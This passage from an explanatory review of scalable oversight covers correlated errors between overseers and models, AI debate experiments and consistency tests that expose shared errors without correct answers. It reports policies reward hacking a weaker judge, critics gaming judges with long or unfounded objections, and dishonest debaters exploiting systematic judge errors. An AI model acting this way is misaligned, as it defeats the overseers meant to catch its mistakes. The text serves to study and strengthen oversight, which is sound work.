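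In their hypothetical example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of them, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that. The errors have a correlation of only about 0.10, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number of cases that both get wrong.

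The model in this example would still catch 84% of the clinicians' errors, compared with 92.5% if its errors were independent of theirs. A hospital might reasonably decide this is good enough. Amoei and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, such as rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, with a lower limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

Few hospitals could check enough cases to apply that rule with confidence. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because the estimate is so uncertain. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60%. The audit also can't detect mistakes in the reference standard.

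A clinician and a model can lose their independence when they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. Clinicians can also defer to the model. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI.

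For this reason, Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their own judgment first and that hospitals send disagreements to a second, independent clinician. They also recommend repeating the audit after each significant update, because a new version can be more accurate overall and still fail more often on the cases clinicians get wrong. To their knowledge, nobody has published such a four-way count for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

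## Debate when both debaters miss the same fact

In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The debaters can point out errors that the judge would miss, but only errors that at least one of them has noticed.

### The hope behind debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the three meant it for problems where people find it hard to judge an AI system's proposed solution.

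Suppose a judge who can't see a picture has to decide whether it shows four apples or five. A single model could falsely claim there are five, and the judge would have little reason to doubt it. With two debaters, the one arguing for four can describe where each apple lies and challenge its opponent to locate a fifth. The opponent then has to invent an apple, and in doing so may contradict something it said earlier.

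Debate depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the original hope that, with two equally capable debaters, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own).

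Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue on nine tasks before judges that were mostly weaker. Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time with nobody to contradict it. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read an article that the judges had not. On the other tasks, the advantage was small or absent.

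### Who has to know the missing fact

In the article tasks, the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. Debate can also help when the judge lacks ability, because a debater can break a hard question down until the judge only has to check something simple. In both cases, only the judge has the gap, and at least one debater can fill it.

Suppose neither debater distinguishes a picture of four apples from an otherwise similar picture of five. By Mahran's argument about conflation, they will argue the same way about both pictures. A judge who reads only the transcript then receives the same input in both cases and must give the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the pictures. A judge who could see the picture might notice the number of apples, but the correction would then come from the judge rather than the debate.

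When a developer uses debate for training, the policy is the debater whose answer earns the reward, and the overseer is the judge and the other debater combined. The other debater helps the judge only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in cases where the policy doesn't.

### Sighted debaters and a judge that cannot see

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate about pictures. The debaters were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, so it could not see the pictures.

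The researchers first had every model answer every question. For each of the six possible pairs of models, they then held debates only on the questions where the two had given different answers. Each model defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge read the debate and each debater's description of the picture, and rated the arguments for relevance, plausibility and detail. It also checked whether each debater's arguments agreed with that debater's description.

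The questions came from three benchmarks: MME (yes/no questions about perception and reasoning), MMMU (college-level questions) and MathVista (visual mathematics). The table shows accuracy on the questions where a model disagreed with its partner.

| Model | Its own answers | After consultancy | After debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 points |
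| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 points |

Much of Molmo-O's gain of nearly 29 points comes from replacing its answers with those of better models. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so choosing between their answers at random gives 50% accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL's smaller gain of 5.5 points is more informative because Qwen2.5-VL was the strongest of the four models, and following its opponents more often would usually have lowered its accuracy.

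Debate's gain is also smaller over the whole test. On average, two models disagreed on about 38% of questions, so a 5.5-point gain on those questions is roughly 2 points overall. Debate did worse when one model was far more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on the yes/no questions. A judge that can't see the picture will sometimes side with the weaker model because it argued well.

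Debate made persuasion depend more on accuracy. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, a model's win rate was close to its accuracy on the questions.

### Errors that nobody debates

The table covers only questions on which the models disagreed. If both models gave the same wrong answer, there was no debate and the answer stood.

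To see how much this matters, take two debaters that each get 30% of yes/no questions wrong, with an error correlation of 0.4. By the false-agreement identity, the share that both get wrong is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.174

The debaters are both wrong on 17.4% of the questions, disagree on 25.2%, and are both right on the remaining 57.4%. Each debater is wrong on 30% of the questions, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 58% of the time (17.4/30) and doesn't dispute the error in front of the judge.

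The table shows how the result changes with the correlation. Without debate, each model is right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of each debater's errors undebated | Accuracy with a perfect judge | Accuracy if the judge is right in 60% of debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 30% | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 58% | 82.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 86% | 74.2% | 70.8% |

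When the correlation is 0.4, a judge that is right in 60% of debates, about as often as the one in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment, adds only 2.5 points. A better judge could add up to 12.6 points, but no judge can correct the other 17.4% of answers.

Adhikari and Lapata don't report how often two models were wrong together, but their other figures allow an estimate for the yes/no questions. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree on a share D of the questions, then

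share both get wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − D) / 2

The four models were wrong on an average of 24.8% of the 2,374 questions. The six pairs produced 4,058 debates, so a pair disagreed on 28.5% of questions on average. The formula implies that both models in a pair were wrong on about 10.5% of questions, compared with 6.1% if their errors were independent. About 43% of a model's errors were therefore never debated. The implied correlation between errors is roughly 0.25, lower than in the worked example, perhaps because the four models differ in training data and skills.

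When a question has more than two options, the two models can also fail by giving different wrong answers. These questions do reach the judge, but neither debater defends the right answer. The judge was allowed to reject both answers, but it couldn't see the picture, so it would have had little basis for choosing a third.

Holding debates only where two models disagree also limits what a model can learn, because the errors they share produce no training examples for that pair. Adhikari and Lapata trained models on the judge's written reasoning for its verdicts and tested them on a benchmark whose debates were left out of the training data. LLaVA-OneVision's average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.5%, and that of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had not taken part in the debates, rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. These gains suggest that some of what the models learned carries over to other questions,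 so the training may still reduce shared errors indirectly, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Making one debater disagree

A developer can assign the two models opposite sides of every question, so that one model always objects to the answer both would otherwise have given, including when that answer is wrong.

Debate may help if the models can detect the error but the original question didn't prompt them to. For example, BAGEL approved a picture with a mismatched shadow until researchers told it the picture contained mistakes. A debater that has to argue for "four apples" may likewise look more carefully for a fifth and fail to find it.

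If the debaters can't tell the two pictures apart, assigning sides doesn't help. The debater arguing for four will make the same case whether the picture shows four or five, so its objection gives the judge no information about the number. Suppose the judge upholds 40% of such objections, whether or not they are justified. It then accepts 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is zero. Assigning sides therefore leads to more debates but still provides no training signal.

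Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments provide some evidence that assigning a debater to argue the other side can help. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argued for whichever answer it preferred, and the judge found right and wrong answers about equally convincing. In *open debate*, the first debater chose an answer and a second had to argue for the other one. The judge did much better than in consultancy when the first debater chose the wrong answer, and only slightly worse when it chose the right one.

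Both debaters were the same model, so the opponent would often have made the same wrong choice if asked, but it could still argue usefully for the right answer. This suggests that two copies of a model sometimes share an error because they fail to use an ability they have. On questions with only two options, though, some wrong choices were probably guesses that another attempt would have reversed.

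Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater that sincerely believes a false answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. If both debaters hold the same misconception, only the one assigned the false answer believes what it is arguing.

One experiment used 145 questions without a settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas, to test how debaters' beliefs affect their arguments. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, first gave their own views several times and in response to different wordings. They then debated with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the views they had stated. But when another model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's stated view as better written.

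If the same holds for factual questions, assigning sides would favour the false answer when the debaters share an error. This is an extrapolation from moral dilemmas, which have no missing fact for the judge to check. When debaters took turns, the second speaker also had a significant advantage, so an assigned side could win for reasons unrelated to truth or belief.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the second debater chooses whether to object. A *proposer* writes a solution, and a *critic*, the same model with different instructions, argues for or against it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marks the solution right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and the researchers could check every solution automatically.

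The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The table shows how much debate changed this score compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
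| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained clear.

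Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's argument as a claim to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge working alone. The judge also checked less of the work once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's argument instead. Because there were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, we can't tell how much each condition matters.

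These results also show that a model can be a useful critic of its own work. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time, so they could recognise some errors they had made as proposers. A weakness in producing answers is therefore not always a gap shared by the critic, even when the proposer and critic are the same model.

In most of their remaining errors, the critics approved wrong solutions. The judge then receives two arguments for the wrong answer and none against it, which could make it more confident than it would have been alone. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges scored within 3 points of their critics, so a judge that relies on its critic will probably also miss much of what the critic misses.

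Longer debates didn't help. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain, and rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second, independent consultant used a similar amount of computation but did worse than debate. The second consultant argued for its own answer and didn't check the first one's.

### Training with an opponent

Elasky and colleagues tested debate only to grade finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as a reward in training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *RLAIF* is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards that people supply in RLHF. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

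The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems and did not change during training. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In debate, the policy also played a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short response before the judge decided. If the solution received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected the solution.

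The baseline policy soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With debate, the verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training with an automatic check of the final answer reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the difference (2.1 of 4.7 points). Accuracy with debate also didn't fall after its peak, which is probably more useful than the gain itself because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

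In early experiments, the critic also tried to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer responses, and the judge came to side with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections.

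Because the same network plays both roles, errors it can't recognise in either could explain part of the remaining 2.6 points. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stopped rising, but another of their experiments suggests a different cause. The critic learned to classify solutions well when they used the true answers to reward correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So the critic could detect more errors than it could get the judge to accept.

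Additional rounds helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Letting the policy reply to the critic then raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round.

### People and models as judges

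In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement. The judges, who included people without expertise in these subjects, chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of these people began with a false belief about the general subject.

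| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But only about 90 people judged after a debate and about 80 after consultancy, so the 9-point difference between the two final scores could be due to chance. Even after a debate, people did not do much better than guessing.

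The larger language models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve, so the researchers also told some models to adopt a false belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the models may have been following the instruction to hold the belief rather than weighing the arguments.

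In this experiment, the gap was most likely in the judge alone. The facts were probably in the debaters' training data, and one debater always had to argue for the true statement. The improvement among people is evidence that a judge can learn such a fact from a debate. The experiment didn't include facts that the debaters had wrong.

### Systematic errors in the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge in a debate as a function H that returns a probability distribution over answers to each question. The debate procedure, M, can consult H as often as it needs to, and the safety claim concerns the whole system, M(H). Repeated sampling can remove H's random mistakes but not its systematic ones, so M(H) has to remain safe even where H is systematically wrong.

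A debater has a reason to find such questions and steer the debate towards them. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggests that juries of diverse judges might reduce the risk. The paper also stresses that good average accuracy isn't enough, because a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could reach.

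Carro and colleagues used their own debates to test juries. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

When three copies of that model discussed the debate, a judge who held the right answer in the minority abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who held the wrong answer in the minority corrected it only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. The debaters argued fixed statements and did not search for the jury's weaknesses, so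 these results don't cover the worst case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries from different model families still do worse than independent judges would.

Discussion among models is sometimes also called debate, although no model has to defend an opposing side. Laddha and colleagues tried this with small models that marked answers right or wrong, and none of the discussions was more accurate than its best participant.

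### Smaller questions and outside checks

The theory of debate makes assumptions about the debaters as well as the judge. Kenton and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the theory's guarantees apply only once training with the judge's verdicts has converged, so they don't cover models that developers only instruct to debate. The theory also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. This assumption fails when both debaters lack the fact that would expose the flaw, however long they train.

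*Recursive debate* is meant to make each judgment easier. The debaters divide a claim into smaller claims, one debater picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the matter directly. For example, they could divide the picture of apples into regions and debate whether each region contains an apple. Two models that can't reliably count to five may still see that a particular corner is empty, so dividing the claim can give them questions they can answer despite their shared gap.

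This doesn't work if the debaters make the same mistake about every part, as when both misread "not bad" as negative. It can also fail if no single part looks wrong. A dishonest debater may present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may then know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge which step fails. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that natural versions of recursive debate run into it.

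Tools can supply evidence that neither debater has. In the picture debates, an object detector could count the apples or report their positions, even where the debaters agreed. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the picture or better ways to check arguments against it. A judge with such access could also reject a detailed description of something that isn't in the picture, which a judge that reads only the transcript might believe.

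How much a tool helps depends on what it checks. In Kenton and colleagues' article tasks, a program confirmed that the passages the debaters quoted appeared in the article. That check stops a debater from inventing a quotation, but it doesn't find a decisive passage that both debaters overlooked. To find that passage, someone would have to search the article without relying on what the debaters quoted.

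## Finding shared errors without correct answers

When a policy and its overseer disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and a developer can investigate. If both make the same error, there is no disagreement to flag it, and their agreement looks the same as if both were right. Comparing their answers with correct ones would reveal the error, but correct answers are often missing where oversight matters most.

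Adding more models that agree does not rule out a shared error. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three models graded consistently with one another, but the highest rank correlation between any of them and the human graders was only 0.33.

A developer can still learn something by asking related questions whose right answers constrain each other.

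### A claim and its complement

Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, so their shared error is detectable without knowing which claim is false.

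A model can accept the false claim of a pair in two ways. It can accept both claims (A), or it can *flip* the pair (F), which means accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. The rate of false agreement is therefore the sum of four parts:

FA = P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

Here P(A₁, F₂) is the share of pairs on which model 1 accepts both claims and model 2 flips. Only P(A₁, A₂) can be measured without correct answers. The other parts can't be negative, so false agreement must be at least P(A₁, A₂), which Gorbett and colleagues call the *consistency floor*.

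In one example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. On 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, which gives a floor of 6%. On the other 4, at least one model flips the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, and the verdicts alone do not show that both models were wrong.

### Shared flips

In a *shared flip*, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts look the same whether "larger" is true or false, so only someone who knows which number is larger can tell whether the models are right.

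Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the best lower bound that can be derived from the verdicts. The best upper bound is the share of pairs on which both models accept a common claim. If that share is 95% in the example, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 95%, and collecting more pairs would not narrow this range.

Methods that estimate errors from agreement can narrow their estimates only by making assumptions. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that errors are independent. For claims about film reviews, its estimated upper limit on false agreement was below the true rate for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

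Complement pairs therefore expose conflation better than they expose misconceptions. A model that conflates two claims, in Mahran's strict sense, gives both the same verdict, so it can't flip them. A model flips a pair when it distinguishes the claims but accepts the false one and rejects the true one. The code judge that treated (1, 2) and (3, 4) as needing to merge had a misconception of this kind, and it could have consistently rejected the opposite claim.

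This also makes more consistent models harder to audit. Suppose a developer trains both models to give opposite verdicts on a claim and its complement, but they still accept the same 10 false claims. All 10 errors are now shared flips, so the floor falls to zero while false agreement stays at 10%.

### Fifteen models and their shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used each model as an overseer both by asking it "Is this claim true?" and taking the probability of "Yes", and by applying a truth probe to its activations. Their *mass-mean* probe finds the average activation for true claims and for false ones, then classifies a new claim by which side of the midpoint it falls on. They also tried logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

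The table shows the proportion of false agreements that the floor certified and the proportion that were shared flips. In the remaining cases, one model accepted both claims and the other flipped.

| Dataset | Answers, certified | Answers, shared flips | Mass-mean probes, certified | Mass-mean probes, shared flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 78% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 30% | 27% | 21% | 47% |
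| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 33% | 29% | 5% | 73% |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 45% | 17% | 34% | 26% |

The models tended to say "yes" too readily, which produces many double acceptances. The floor computed from their ordinary answers certified 71% to 98% of false agreements. For the table, the researchers raised the threshold for accepting a claim until the answers yielded as many acceptances as the probes.

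The researchers had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent verdicts. When they trained mass-mean probes on only one claim per pair, the certified share on BoolQ rose from 5% to 20%. This supports the worry that training for consistency makes the test miss shared errors.

The floor is still useful as a warning. On RTE, BoolQ and IMDB, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted in their adjusted answers were false, depending on the dataset. The floor computed from the complement pairs alone was 2% to 11%.

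### Accuracy, independence and model families

Activation probes shared fewer errors than the models' answers did. To find out why, Gorbett and colleagues applied the false-agreement identity to all five datasets (the four compared above plus TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions).

| What the overseer uses | Expected if errors were independent | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
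| Answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from higher accuracy. The average error correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers, so reading activations did not make the overseers more independent. The comparison also favours the probes, because only they were trained on correct labels.

Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied much more across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

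Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and both were less accurate than average. Among the other three families, cross-family pairing reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes.

Choosing the least correlated pair of models could be worse than ignoring correlation. On Geometry of Truth, that pair was less accurate and so had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. A similarity measure such as CAPA, which requires correct answers, is therefore not enough to choose an overseer.

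The percentages may not apply to a judge in ordinary use, because these models judged fixed claims rather than each other's outputs, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning. A similar overseer could find a policy's own claims harder to reject, and reasoning could remove some contradictions without removing the errors behind them.

### Ranking the claims both models accept

The floor gives a minimum number of shared errors but doesn't show which of the jointly accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations to rank those claims by how likely they were to be false.

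With mass-mean probes, the detector's AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.82 on the dataset it had trained on. On new datasets, it scored 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic ones. With mass-mean probes, it did worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of dataset and model pair.

On Geometry of Truth, reviewing the 10% of accepted claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious found 78% of the false agreements. This fell to 38% when the detector was trained on the other datasets instead.

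The detector didn't need activations from both models. A version trained on the better single model's activations did slightly better, and the two models' ordinary logistic truth probes reached 0.90 on the same claims. Many shared errors therefore occurred even though the activations contained evidence against the claim. This looks more like a failure to use information than a lack of it, although the probes needed correct labels to learn to extract that information.

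A simpler ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It orders claims by how close the less confident probe is to its decision boundary, with the closest ranked most suspicious. This scored 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, both better than a detector transferred from other data. It would still miss an error that both probes make confidently.

### Consistency tests for single models

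Complement pairs extend an older way of testing single models. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general form, in which inputs that satisfy a known relation P must have correct answers that satisfy a known relation Q. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Consistency checks can reveal errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so if Leela rates the two boards differently, at least one rating is wrong. Its ratings run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a test of 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1% of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A search designed to provoke such failures found up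 to nine times as many as random sampling.

Relations other than negation and symmetry can also reveal errors. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether defendants should get bail, then asked again after making each criminal record worse. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, its answer changed from no to yes, which a person can see is inconsistent without knowing the right bail decision.

Passing one consistency test is weak evidence that a model will pass others. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast events and their opposites, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of questions. Prompting the model to consider both questions together reduced that share to 2.9% but didn't reduce violations of Bayes' rule or inconsistency between paraphrases.

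Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. *LGMT* (2026) derives 20 kinds of input change from formal logic and found that six language models gave inconsistent answers on general reasoning tests, especially after changes to symbols or conclusions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that testing against correct labels still exposes more faults than testing for consistency.

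### Mirrored scenes and changed counts

A picture and its mirror image can form a complement pair. Suppose the picture shows a cup clearly to one side of a plate. "The cup is to the left of the plate" is true of exactly one of the two pictures, so an overseer that accepts it for both has made an error. If the policy also accepts it for both, they share the error.

For a model that gives scores, the test can separate sensitivity to position from other preferences. Let d be a picture's score for "left" minus its score for "right". The subtraction cancels the scorer's preference for attractive pictures, as in the fixed-picture tests by Su and colleagues. If d is 0.10 for the original picture and 0.08 for its mirror image, the scorer is wrong about one of them, because d should have changed sign.

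If mirroring changes nothing relevant except the cup's position, half the sum of the two values, 0.09, is a general preference for the word "left". Half their difference, 0.01, is the effect of the cup's position. The difference would be zero for a scorer that ignores position. A scorer that consistently confuses left and right would still pass the sign test, because its preference would also reverse after mirroring.

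Counting needs different relations. If a program places two copies of a picture side by side, a judge's count should double. If someone removes one apple from a picture, "there are exactly five apples" can't be true both before and after. A judge that accepts the claim both times is wrong at least once, but one that rejects it both times may be right, since the picture could have gone from four apples to three.

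Changing "four apples" to "five apples" in the prompt is easier, but it only shows whether the score changes. Su and colleagues could tell whether the score changed in the right direction because they knew the correct caption. Negating a caption works without knowing the correct one, because a yes-or-no judge should reverse its answer.

A score can also change when it should stay the same. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested five metrics, including CLIPScore and a language-model judge, using captions such as "There is a dog", which stay true when the picture is upside down. All five scored the upside-down pictures about 6% to 8% higher. Moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised scores by about 7% to 9%.

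All five metrics moved in the same direction, so comparing them would not have exposed the bias. People checked 480 of the altered pairs and found both versions acceptable in 97.3%. When two systems' average scores differed by 0.7%, such changes reversed their ranking in up to about 37% of cases.

*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses mirrored pictures and similar changes for training. It specifies how each change affects the right answer and which questions it applies to. For example, mirroring swaps "left" and "right" but is unsuitable for questions about written text.

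The training gives a bonus for consistency only if at least one answer is known to be correct, which for a valid pair means both must be correct. Without that condition, the model could earn the bonus with answers that are consistent but wrong, and training could replace visible contradictions with errors that a consistency check would miss.

### Altered inputs for judges and reward models

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language-model judges without human labels. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair among six answers, once in each order. The judge should prefer the same answer in both orders or call a tie both times.

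When the six answers came from different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When all six came from one model, as they would in best-of-N, these rates rose to 25% and 44%. People were inconsistent on 33% of the harder pairs, but different people saw each order, so this rate includes ordinary disagreement between people.

The researchers also counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 on the harder set. So if a correct ranking exists, at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Most of this bound comes from verdicts that changed when the order of the pair was swapped, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) add little.

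Developers can test a reward model by changing the style of a response while keeping its meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, which applies 28 such changes and causes large drops in reward models' accuracy. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response in individual preference pairs with plainer formatting or less padding, then checks whether the reward model now scores the rejected response higher. Such tests can show that a reward model relies on style, but not that it can detect a factual error.

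Repeating the same input is a much weaker test. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models score each of 300 responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, although the nine human graders agreed closely. These are old models, but a newer judge could also make the same mistake every time.

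### What the tests need

A consistency test needs a valid complement pair. If both claims are true, accepting both is correct, and the floor no longer guarantees a shared error. Automatically written pairs are often invalid in less obvious ways.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, had Claude Opus 5 invent tests for judges of qualities such as toxicity and faithfulness to a source. In one toxicity test, it added a belittling passage without swear words to a neutral text, which should not lower the toxicity score. They required three things of each test:

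- The planned change and its expected effect fit what the judge is supposed to measure.
- The new text actually contains the planned change.
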